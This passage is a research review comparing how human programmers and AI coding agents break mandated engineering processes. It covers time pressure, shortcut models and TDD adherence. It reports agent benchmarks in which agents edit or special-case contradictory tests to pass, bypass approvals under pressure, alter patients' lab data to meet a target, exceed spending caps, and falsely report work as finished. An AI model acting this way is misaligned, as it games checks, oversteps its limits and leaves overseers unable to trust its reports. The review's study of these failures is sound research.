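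The assumption behind this formula may be wrong. Developers who remove the traces of an agent may also edit its work more carefully, or they may hide their use of agents mainly on small changes that need no tests. Milanese and colleagues therefore warn that the error could go in either direction and call their comparison group "primarily" human.

### Merged, public and not necessarily required

The Java study includes only merged pull requests, so it describes what projects accepted after any review. A reviewer may have asked for missing tests before approving a change, so the agent's first attempt could have been worse than the merged version. This applies to people's work too, but not necessarily to the same extent, since projects merged the median agent-supported pull request within 0.6 hours and the median human one after 9.7 hours.

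Requiring work from both people and agents also excludes most repositories. Milanese and colleagues began with 22,932 Java repositories that had signs of agent activity and kept 391, mostly small ones, with a median of three authors and three stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Dautovi and Wu found no suitable human match for 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests they sampled. The matched pull requests contained tests less often than the unmatched ones (32.5% against 45.8%), so their results may not apply to projects where agents work mostly alone. All of these repositories are public, and a company with paid staff and compulsory approvals could see a different pattern.

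Agent results also depend on the supervising developer. Developers may give agents the tasks that are easiest to test, and they may tell agents to write tests that they wouldn't write themselves. Tests in an agent's pull request could therefore reflect the agent's habits, the developer's instructions or the project's rules.

These researchers counted tests and reviews without establishing which projects required them. People changed tests in 45.8% of their pull requests, but they didn't necessarily break a rule in the rest, because a change to well-tested code may need no new test. To measure adherence, researchers would have to start with a written rule that applies to both people and agents and count only the changes it covers. None of these studies does that, so their finding that agents add tests more often doesn't show that agents follow mandates better.

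## What pressure does to adherence in people and in agents

A repository records what people and agents submitted, but not how much pressure they were under. Pressure could change the human baseline a good deal, because a programmer who asks for a review in a quiet week may skip it the night before a release.

### Faster work, fewer checks

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers on the subject. Among those that measured results, nine found that time pressure made work more efficient, although in two of the nine the benefit disappeared when the pressure became too great. Two papers found lower efficiency. Nine papers found that quality fell, and the three that found the opposite had weak evidence.

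The review also gives some idea which steps people drop. Rahmandad and Weiss concluded from interviews that developers under pressure work harder but start to skip code reviews, unit tests and documentation. Interviewees in another study said they largely ignored refactoring. Programmers told to use TDD often neglect that step even without a deadline. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle, more than named any other.

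These accounts don't show how often people skip the steps. Deadlines may also get more blame than they deserve. In another survey about why code departed from its agreed design, respondents rated deadlines the least important of the listed reasons, and 27% said deadlines were never a cause.

People can sometimes speed up without skipping anything. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 54 students at Aalto University in Finland. Each student read the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, wrote test cases for them and listed the defects in the requirements. Most students did this twice, once under time pressure and once without, which gave 97 observations. To create pressure, the researchers multiplied a student's score by a number that fell with every minute, from 1.8 after five minutes to 0.2 after 85.

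| | Pressure | No pressure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.19 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.02 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.28 |

The effect size (Cohen's *d*) measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Under pressure, the students worked much faster and found slightly fewer defects, though chance could explain the drop in defects found. The 95% interval for that effect runs from −0.59 to 0.20, so a moderate drop is still possible.

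However, the students had little to gain by skipping tasks. The researchers scored everything they handed in, so anyone who left out a task lost points. In ordinary work, a skipped step may go unnoticed.

Pressure can also make people do a required step less well without skipping it. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), a set of experiments with software testers, found that time pressure increased confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that the software works instead of trying to make it fail. A log would still show the required testing as done.

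### When skipping a step pays

A simple rule can describe the choice. A programmer who cares only about costs skips a required step if:

value of the time saved > chance of being caught × penalty + chance of a defect × cost of the defect

In this invented example, a required review takes two hours. A programmer who skips it has a 10% chance of being caught and a 5% chance of releasing a defect that the review would have found.

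| | Deadline in two weeks | Deadline tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Value of two hours | 2 × $50 = $100 | 2 × $100 = $200 |
| Expected penalty | 10% × $500 = $50 | $50 |
| Expected cost of a defect | 5% × $2,000 = $100 | $100 |
| Choice | Get the review ($100 < $150) | Skip it ($200 > $150) |

The review is as useful as before, but the programmer's time is now worth more. Once an hour is worth more than $75, the programmer skips the review. If another team has to pay for the defects, the programmer skips it even with two weeks to go, because the two hours are worth $100 and the expected penalty is only $50.

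Lavallée and Robillard (2015), in *Why Good Developers Write Bad Code*, observed teams that left a repair for others to make. They followed a software project at a large telecommunications company through 36 weekly meetings over ten months. Repairing one piece of software that the project relied on required a formal change request and about 20 days of one person's work. A team could instead write a patch for its own use in about five days. Twelve teams had done so, which took about 60 days of work in total, three times as much as the repair. The developers said, "Eventually, one team will need to bear the cost of fixing this."

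A manager in marketing blamed tight budgets, but the developers said deadlines worried them more. The patches probably broke no rule. They were attractive partly because the official route was slow and expensive, so a mandated process can itself add to the pressure to bypass it. After poorly tested changes caused trouble for users, the company had also introduced a strict procedure for submitting code. It applied this even to test systems still being set up, which delayed the work further.

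### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

The simple rule considers each programmer separately, but the consequences of being late also depend on whether colleagues are late. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models this mathematically. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarized the study in *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), which gives the example of a team that was late with software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system. They met the deadline, but a few months later the crash shut the factory down, which cost more than a delay would have.

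*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who work for one manager. Each gets a deadline that is unrealistic with probability *p*, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. A developer with an unrealistic one can either do good work and report a delay, or take a shortcut and finish on time. The manager can see delays but not shortcuts.

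The developers face three possible penalties:

- *C* is the harm to a developer's career from being late when the other developer is on time.
- *Q*₁ is the harm to each of them from poor software if one takes a shortcut.
- *Q*₂ is the harm to each of them if both take shortcuts.

The model assumes that *C* is the largest and *Q*₁ the smallest. Suppose that Ann has an unrealistic deadline and expects Ben to report a delay if he has one too. If she reports hers, she pays *C* only when Ben is on time, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If she takes a shortcut, she pays *Q*₁. Reporting the delay costs her no more than the shortcut if:

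(1 − *p*) × *C* ≤ *Q*₁, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *Q*₁ ÷ *C*

With *C* = 4 and *Q*₁ = 2, the threshold is 50%. Below it, the model predicts that developers take a shortcut whenever their deadline is unrealistic, but above it they take none, because delays are so common that nobody looks bad for reporting one. Austin therefore advises managers to plan with generous estimates but give developers deadlines that few of them regularly meet.

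This prediction assumes that Ann and Ben trust each other not to take shortcuts. If Ann expects Ben to take them, she expects him to always appear on time, so taking a shortcut is better for her at any value of *p*. Shortcuts can therefore persist above the threshold.

Basten and colleagues tested the model on students in Germany and set the payments so that the threshold was 50%. In the first experiment the students only chose between the two options, and in the second they did small web-programming tasks. The last column below is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of deadlines, realistic or not.

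| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per deadline of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, 48 students | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming, 124 students | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

In a programming experiment by Basten and colleagues, students who faced an unrealistic deadline were less likely to take a shortcut when such deadlines were common, as Austin predicted, but shortcuts never disappeared at the threshold. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality. However, the total number of shortcuts rose because there were so many more unrealistic deadlines, so the experiment gives managers little reason to try it. When 90% of deadlines were unrealistic, students took a shortcut on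 36% of all deadlines, compared with 26% when unrealistic deadlines were least common.

### What plays the part of a deadline for an agent

An agent doesn't get tired or want to go home, so a deadline can affect it only through the text it reads and the limits of its harness. A deadline mentioned only once may have little effect. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed the fewest deals when they learned the time limit only at the start, more when they saw a running countdown, and the most when they were reminded at every turn to act urgently, although the reminder didn't say how much time was left.

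Urgent wording can also affect whether agents keep rules. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a task that an agent could not complete without breaking a rule. Without urgent wording, the agent refused and explained why. Under high pressure, it began to treat the rule as a negotiable guideline and then broke it.

*BazaarBench* (2026) added sales targets and deadlines to the prompt for agents trading goods in a simulated market. Attempts to promise the same item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107 across five models. The agents also made about a third more deals, so some of the increase may reflect more trading.

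Agents can also break a limit under mild pressure. *EAIR* (2026) compared mild and strong performance pressure on groups of agents that handled customer complaints and could make payments. The groups exceeded a $40 spending cap in 48 of 60 trials, and spent an average of $63 under mild pressure and $72 under strong pressure. In 47 of the 48 cases, several agents made payments that were each within the rules but together exceeded the cap.

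### Tasks that agents can't finish within the rules

The closest counterpart to an unrealistic deadline is a task that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. If the correct answer under the specification was 2, a test might require 3. The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty one. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions, whether by editing a test or by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it required.

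On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Strict wording helped much more on short exercises, where it cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%, than on the contradictory tests in real projects, where it cut the rate from 66% to 54%.

The harness also pushed agents to continue by reporting failed tests and letting them try again up to ten times. Across all models, this feedback raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. When the researchers let agents end the session by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. This option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. The result for the OpenAI models resembles Austin's prediction that people take fewer shortcuts when they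 can admit a problem with little penalty.

These models are several generations old, but newer ones show the same tendency. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 97 office and technical tasks. In one task, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. Nobody was available to provide the second, so the agent could comply only by stopping and reporting back.

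The researchers ran each task with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the agent had instructions not to stop until the task was fully done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

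Half of the additional violations came before the harness had sent the agent back even once, so the opening instruction to finish was enough to cause many of them. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the agent had seen the rule before it first used a work tool.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Persistence had its largest effect, 22.3 percentage points, on tasks in which the agent could bypass a control on changes, such as the approval needed to release software. These tasks are the most like a mandated engineering process. But in every task the rule blocked the goal, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents break rules in routine work.

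Performance targets produce similar conflicts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach a target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial but found only 30, so it changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients in the database to make them eligible.

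In updated results for 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed violations in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. The violation rate fell between older and newer models in five product families but rose in four, so newer models were not reliably better.

Li and colleagues also varied how firmly the prompt demanded the result. Averaged over the models, agents committed violations in 29% of runs when the prompt only made the target attractive and in 33% when it ordered them to reach it. Both versions had a target, so the experiment can't show how many violations the targets caused.

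Some recent models do follow a rule under pressure. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed agents to make a change without the required verification. Two GPT-6 models and three others never made the unverified change in 960 conversations each, and they still carried out at least 98% of verified requests. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, made it in 58 of 672 conversations, usually after the user claimed to have authority. The verification requirement is a restraint rule, like the open-source bans on AI contributions that agents ignored almost completely. A single clear check before one action may be easier to follow than a policy that rules out the whole task.

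### Long sessions and arguments in the code

Pressure can also build up over a session. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original instructions. They gave coding agents 12 consecutive programming requests in random order, with a rule in AGENTS.md that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to write test passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. Another required it to check a user's identity with the faster of two methods, which was insecure.

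The researchers paired convenience with security, efficiency with security, and usefulness with privacy. For each pair, they tested rules favoring each side, with and without code comments that argued against the rule. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal compliance. The researchers ran each of three models ten times in every condition and used a program to check for violations at each step.

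The agents broke rules much more readily when the comments appealed to security or privacy. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It also went from never breaking a rule against anonymising user data to breaking it almost constantly when comments objected to the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule without such comments, but it broke rules when the comments appealed to privacy or argued against passwords in the code. In one test, Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and stopped anonymising data when the comments said this made the data less useful.

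Because the requests came in random order, harder tasks at the end can't explain the drift. But the agents saw more hostile comments as the session grew longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of length and repeated argument. Violations also increased in some runs without comments. A language model that read those runs found no sign that the agents had intended to break the rule, so they may have lost track of it.

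A careful programmer might also hesitate to put passwords in the code after a colleague's security warning. The programmer could ask which instruction takes priority, whereas these agents often decided without asking.

### Finishing the task and saving effort

People and agents both break rules to finish tasks, but an account of how people decide to do so doesn't transfer easily to agents. A programmer may skip a review to save two hours, while agents that break rules often do more work. In Unfinished-Bench, persistence raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41.

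*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, has more direct evidence. Runs that achieved every required result but broke a rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that also kept the rules. The difference shrank to six steps between runs by the same model on the same task, so harder tasks probably account for much of it. The run that broke a rule was shorter in only a third of these 75 pairs.

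In runs that achieved every required result, agents typically committed their first violation 42% of the way through, so they weren't simply running out of steps. This is only indirect evidence about token limits, which cap how much text an agent can process and may be its closest equivalent to a deadline. A direct test would give the same agent the same task with different token limits.

Nobody seems to have put people and agents under the same pressure and counted the steps they skipped, so it isn't clear which group skips more. But the remedy may differ, because an agent has no personal time to protect. Moving a deadline back gives a programmer time to get the review, but it may do little for an agent that is still instructed not to stop until the task is done.

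## Whether the violations of people and agents are alike

A missing test looks the same in a log whether the programmer forgot it, considered it pointless or had never heard of the rule. The reason matters because a reminder may help someone who forgot but probably won't help someone who thinks the rule wastes time. So to compare people with agents, we need some idea of why each skips a required step.

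### Errors and deliberate violations

The psychologist James Reason classifies human failures by intention. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, divides errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. The next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, covers deliberate departures from the rules, which people usually make without intending harm. The software examples below are invented.

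| Type | What happens | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An action doesn't go as planned | Runs the tests on yesterday's version of the code |
| Lapse | The person forgets | Puts off the linter until after a meeting, then never runs it |
| Mistake | The plan itself is wrong | Believes that settings files don't need a review, and merges one without it |
| Routine violation | The person habitually takes a shortcut that nobody punishes | Approves colleagues' small changes without reading them |
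| Optimising violation | The person pursues a private goal, such as excitement | Skips the test because building the feature is more fun |
| Necessary violation | The rules leave no way to do the job | Merges an urgent fix alone because the project has no second maintainer |
| Exceptional violation | The person breaks a rule in an unfamiliar situation | Edits the live code by hand during an outage that nobody had planned for |

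Reason uses the word "violation" only for the deliberate kinds. A slip, lapse or mistake that leaves out a required step is also a violation under the broader definition used so far.

An omitted step is hard to classify because it can have many causes, and a repository rarely shows which one was responsible. Someone may never plan to run the linter, may forget the plan, may skip the step while working, or may fail to notice afterwards that it is missing. James Reason argues that omissions are the most frequent type of human error because they can arise at any of these stages.

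Researchers therefore need to know the circumstances of people's violations to sort them. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* sorts 31 violations in community pharmacies into 14 routine, four optimising, eight situational (another word for necessary) and five exceptional ones. For example, staff committed a situational violation when they skipped parts of an accuracy check because of a high workload. None of the studies of programmers described so far sorts skipped steps in this way.

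### Which labels fit an agent

Some agents' logs include written reasoning, but the reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it. Labels that don't depend on intention are therefore safer.

Necessary violations are the easiest to identify, because Reason traces them to the workplace and not to the worker. The British Rail rule book prohibited staff from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met, so staff could not join those wagons right away without breaking the rule. An agent that has to pass a test that contradicts its instructions is in a similar position, and researchers can see this from the task alone.

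Slips, lapses and mistakes also leave some signs. An agent may say it will test one program and then test another, which looks like a slip. It may follow a rule for several requests and then stop, which looks like a lapse. Its written plan may misstate the rule, which looks like a mistake.

Reason's category of routine violations only partly fits agents. Researchers can see from logs that an agent skips the same step in session after session even when nothing prevents it from doing the step, but Reason explains such shortcuts by people's preference for the least effort. Optimising violations fit only if we assume that an agent can be bored or want to show off. Researchers would need to know which situations were unfamiliar to the model to recognise an exceptional violation, and the companies that train models seldom publish enough about their data to determine this.

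### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses developers' complaints to study agents' failures in everyday work. It draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their conversations with agents public. Some developers worked in code editors, and others used the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

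A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, it discarded candidates that the conversation didn't support, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode. An episode could have several labels, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

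| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
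| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Many of the constraints had little to do with a mandated process. Some developers told the agent to mark a task as done only after they approved it, but others only wanted it to reuse a to-do list or stop asking for confirmation. The model also sometimes applied the label loosely. In one of the published examples, an agent repeatedly made changes that, according to the developer, destroyed user data. Tang and colleagues write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible, although the category is meant for explicit constraints.

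In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

The labels explain less about why agents broke constraints. The model labeled 73.68% of these violations "instruction-following failure", a residual category for instructions that the agent had clearly received but not followed, which is closer to a description than an explanation. Across all episodes, the model attributed 4.30% to lost context and 2.44% to an agent's default habits, and it could not determine the cause in 26.85%. Its cause labels matched the experts' agreed labels only 72% of the time, and the experts had agreed with each other on 65% before they discussed their differences.

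Agents seldom corrected themselves in the episodes studied. Only 1,504 episodes included enough of the conversation to show how the problem ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% (about 45 episodes) it did so unprompted. Self-correction is more common than these figures suggest, because the study counts only problems that a developer complained about, which usually excludes errors the agent fixed before the developer noticed them.

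### Why a share of complaints is not a violation rate

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell each month by about eight per 1,000 developer messages, while constraint violations made up a growing share of the episodes. That share can grow without violations becoming more common, as this invented example shows.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Developer messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
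| Episodes of all kinds | 100 | 50 |
| Constraint violations | 30 | 20 |
| Share of episodes | 30% | 40% |

Constraint violations fell by a third in the example, but their share rose because other problems fell faster.

The real figures for editors and the command line show a similar effect. Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes on the command line, but developers there had fewer episodes overall, at 0.051 per message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each rate by the share of episodes that were constraint violations gives roughly 25 violations per 1,000 messages on the command line and 43 in editors.

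Even these are not violation rates, because a message may involve several rules or none. Developers also can't complain about skipped checks they never notice. And when they fix faulty code without complaining, constraint violations make up a larger share of the complaints.

The trends are also uncertain. Command-line sessions had a lower rate of episodes and came mostly from the later months, which could explain part of the overall decline. The rise in the share of constraint violations is a more solid finding because it occurred in both settings. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose overall, but the increase was not statistically significant in either setting alone.

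### Five points of comparison

The table shows how much is known about five possible similarities. "Measured" means researchers counted the behaviour in software work, though not always in a form that allows direct comparison. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect or comes from another kind of work.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing that the rule exists | Inferred | Measured |
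| Forgetting the rule | Inferred | Inferred |
| Judging the step not worth its cost | Inferred | Unknown |
| Misreporting what they did | Measured | Measured |
| Repeating one another's violations | Inferred | Inferred |

An agent's log shows whether it opened a file, and the agents tested by Yang and colleagues hardly ever opened the one with the rule. In the llama.cpp project, for example, AGENTS.md contains rules on refusing and handing over work, which an agent sees at once, but the rules on disclosure and verification are in the contributing guidelines and the pull request template. Yang and colleagues write that a human developer usually checks those places, but didn't test this. Evidence from other industries gives some reason to doubt that they do. In a survey of 4,000 people at an English petrochemical plant, described by Reason, only 58% said they had the procedure open in front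 of them while doing a job. Some workers said that people didn't follow procedures because they didn't know the procedures existed.

Ignorance can't explain all of the agents' violations, since quoting a rule in AGENTS.md barely changed how often they ran the required checks.

Forgetting probably works differently in people and agents. A person has to remember an intention until the right moment, and an interruption can make them lose their place and skip a step. For an agent, a rule usually stays in the model's input unless the harness shortens or removes it. An agent can still stop following a rule that is in its input, but it is unclear whether that counts as forgetting. Tang and colleagues' figure of 4.30% for lost context rests only on a model's reading of the conversation. A better test would check whether the rule was still in the input when the agent broke it.

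People do seem to weigh costs. Reason describes a mental balance sheet on which a shortcut saves time or gets the job done, while an accident or punishment seems unlikely. In a study of 182 workers on a North Sea oil platform, four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking:

- whether workers expected to break rules
- whether they had the opportunity to work in another way
- how skilled and superior they felt
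- how well the work was planned

A rival explanation based on supervision and punishment accounted for only 20%. Programmers' descriptions of what they drop before a deadline are consistent with these results, but no study described here measures the same factors in software teams.

Whether agents weigh costs in any similar sense is unknown, and breaking a rule often takes them more steps, not fewer.

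### Errors in what people and agents report

Software engineers who use the Personal Software Process record their own working time and defects, and use the data to improve. Ten people on a course kept these records by hand for 89 projects, and their data contained 1,539 errors, about 17 per project. Ninety of the errors were combinations of figures that could not be true. Correcting the data significantly changed some of the results, including the share of defects the programmers had caught early.

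Those errors don't show that anyone lied. Filling in detailed logs by hand is tedious, and people also misjudge simpler things, such as how much of their time they spend testing.

Agents' false reports often concern whether the work is finished. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked an agent to check every part of a task. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete and working, but the developer then hit an error caused by a missing database column. More than a quarter of the inaccurate self-reports also involved a broken constraint, where the agent said it had met a condition that it had not. Dhuri notes that some agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment wrote "all tests pass" without running a matching check.

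We can't conclude from this that agents misreport more than people do. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, and developers are much more likely to complain about a false claim of success than about a report that understates what the agent did. The course data counts errors in records, not false claims that a required step was done. A fair comparison would have people and agents fill in the same checklist and then check their answers against a log.

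### When copies fail together

A team's safeguards are less effective when its members miss the same things. Suppose an author and a reviewer each overlook a required check on 10% of changes. If their oversights are independent, both miss the check on 1% of changes. If they are copies of one model and always fail on the same changes, both miss it on 10%.

People's failures aren't independent either. Some situations keep producing the same error in different people, and Reason calls these "error traps". On British railways, for example, a few signals accounted for a large share of the cases in which drivers passed a red light.

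In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by agents, using different combinations of harness, model and programming language. They ran each program on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same error, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

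That experiment produced only one program per combination, so it can't show how alike two copies of the same model are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared repeated attempts by 12 models on 224 programming problems. They simulated groups of programs that decide by majority vote, which corrects an error only if most of the group avoids it. Groups of five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

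Forecasting shows the same pattern. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.679, compared with 0.396 for different models. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Ten agents on the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models about 2.2.

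These studies all measured wrong answers rather than skipped steps. Copies of a model probably also tend to skip the same steps, and agents' tendency to follow a rule either always or never is some evidence for this. But Voria and colleagues had only a few relevant commits for most rules, and agents in the same project also share the same files, which might explain the pattern. Researchers could test this by giving the same rules to many copies of several models and to many people, then counting how often members of each group skip the same step.

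### Familiar shortcuts or a superficial likeness

The strongest reason to think agents reproduce human shortcuts is that many human violations come from faults in the rules. Reason writes that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. Some gave wrong information or were out of date, and others were unworkable or unknown to the staff. Agents' context files can have similar faults. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that almost one in five rules about a program's structure was already broken when it was written, usually by older code, and stayed broken.

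An agent in such a project reads the rule and then sees a lot of code that ignores it, as a new employee would. Reason notes that routine violations flourish where nobody punishes them or rewards compliance. Agents also use models trained on code and text that people wrote, so they have probably picked up some of people's habits. In the same projects, agent-assisted commits broke the structural rules slightly more often than other commits (0.29% against 0.16%), but the comparison rests on only 14 violations, so the difference could be due to chance.

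The violations of people and agents may not be deeply alike, because the same behaviour can have different causes and need different remedies. Much of Reason's account depends on saving time, enjoying risk, feeling skilled or fearing punishment, and nobody has shown that any of these has a counterpart in an agent. A programmer can remember a correction the next day, but an agent generally starts a new session without it unless someone has written it down or the harness has stored it. In Tang and colleagues' data, the next session had a visible failure 51.9% of the time after a session with one, and 33.6% of the time after a session without one. Some of that difference may reflect difficult projects or demanding developers.

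Persuading a programmer to stop skipping reviews changes one person's work, but updating a model can change the behaviour of every agent that runs on it, for better or worse.

Violations by people and agents seem alike when the rule or the task causes them. If a rule is hidden, outdated or impossible to follow, people and agents will both break it, and rewriting the rule should help both. The likeness is much less convincing for deliberate shortcuts, because the evidence that violators weigh the pros and cons comes only from people. An experiment could test this directly by giving people and agents the same required check and varying whether it takes a minute or an hour. If people skip the longer check more often and agents skip both equally often, saving time explains the human violations but not the agents'.

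## Whether following the process makes better software

Teams that set a target for process adherence assume that violations do harm. If violations don't affect the software, a team that raises its adherence from 60% to 90% may have gained only extra work. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing how closely people or agents followed a process with how well their programs worked.

### Close and loose followers of TDD

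Fucci, Turhan and Oivo (2014), in *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development*, studied students at the University of Oulu in Finland. After 20 hours of training, the students had three hours to write a bowling score program, which the researchers had divided into 13 small features. Fifteen students worked alone and 14 in pairs, giving 22 usable results. The researchers measured adherence as the share of logged work episodes that complied with test-driven development.

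The researchers judged the programs with their own tests. A feature counted as delivered if it passed at least half of its tests, and quality was the average share of checks that the delivered features passed. Productivity was the share of the 13 features delivered. For each outcome, they fitted a straight line:

outcome = *a* + *b* × adherence

If adherence helps, *b* should be clearly above zero. The p-value is the chance of finding a slope at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

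| Outcome | Correlation with adherence | p-value of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Productivity | −0.06 | 0.80 |
| Number of tests written | −0.19 | 0.39 |
| Share of code the tests ran | −0.36 | 0.09 |

None of the four correlations was significant, but this is weak evidence that adherence makes no difference. With 22 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.42 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about three times out of four, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 data points. The observed correlation of 0.28 for quality is compatible with anything from a slight negative correlation to a strong positive one (roughly −0.16 to 0.63), so the study only makes it unlikely that adherence determines most of a program's quality.

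There was also little variation to explain. Half of the results had adherence of 85% or more, and quality ranged only from 78% to 100%, partly because the quality measure excluded undelivered features.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment a year later, which they describe in *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*. Among 18 students using TDD, the fitted line was:

quality = 81.65 + 0.09 × adherence

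By this formula, a student with 100% adherence would score 4.5 points higher than one with 50%. The p-value was again 0.09, but the researchers reported a relationship this time because they had set the threshold at 0.10 to allow for the small sample. Under their 2014 threshold, it would have been another null result. They found no significant relationship between adherence and productivity.

The experiment also had 16 students who wrote their tests after the code. Their average quality was 89.9%, compared with 87.4% for the TDD group, a difference that chance could easily explain. So even if students who followed TDD more closely did produce higher-quality work, TDD gave the group no visible advantage. Any such link may exist because stronger students are better at both following instructions and programming.

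Two reviews that the researchers summarise, each covering more than 30 experiments, are more favourable to TDD. Both found better quality overall, and the later one found the improvement in companies, along with somewhat lower productivity. But according to both reviews, the experiments may not have established whether people told to use TDD did.

### Which part of TDD matters

A single adherence score can hide a useful habit by combining it with useless ones. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) therefore splits TDD into four parts. It uses 82 logged sessions by 39 professionals at two companies, apparently from the same workshops that produced the 66% adherence figure for newly trained professionals. Participants were told to use TDD in some sessions and to write a test after each small piece of code in others, and the researchers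 pooled both kinds of session.

| Part of TDD | What the researchers measured | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Median length of a cycle | −0.27 |
| Uniformity | Typical deviation from that length | −0.36 |
| Sequencing | Share of cycles that were test-first | 0.12 |
| Refactoring | Share of cycles spent tidying code | −0.11 |

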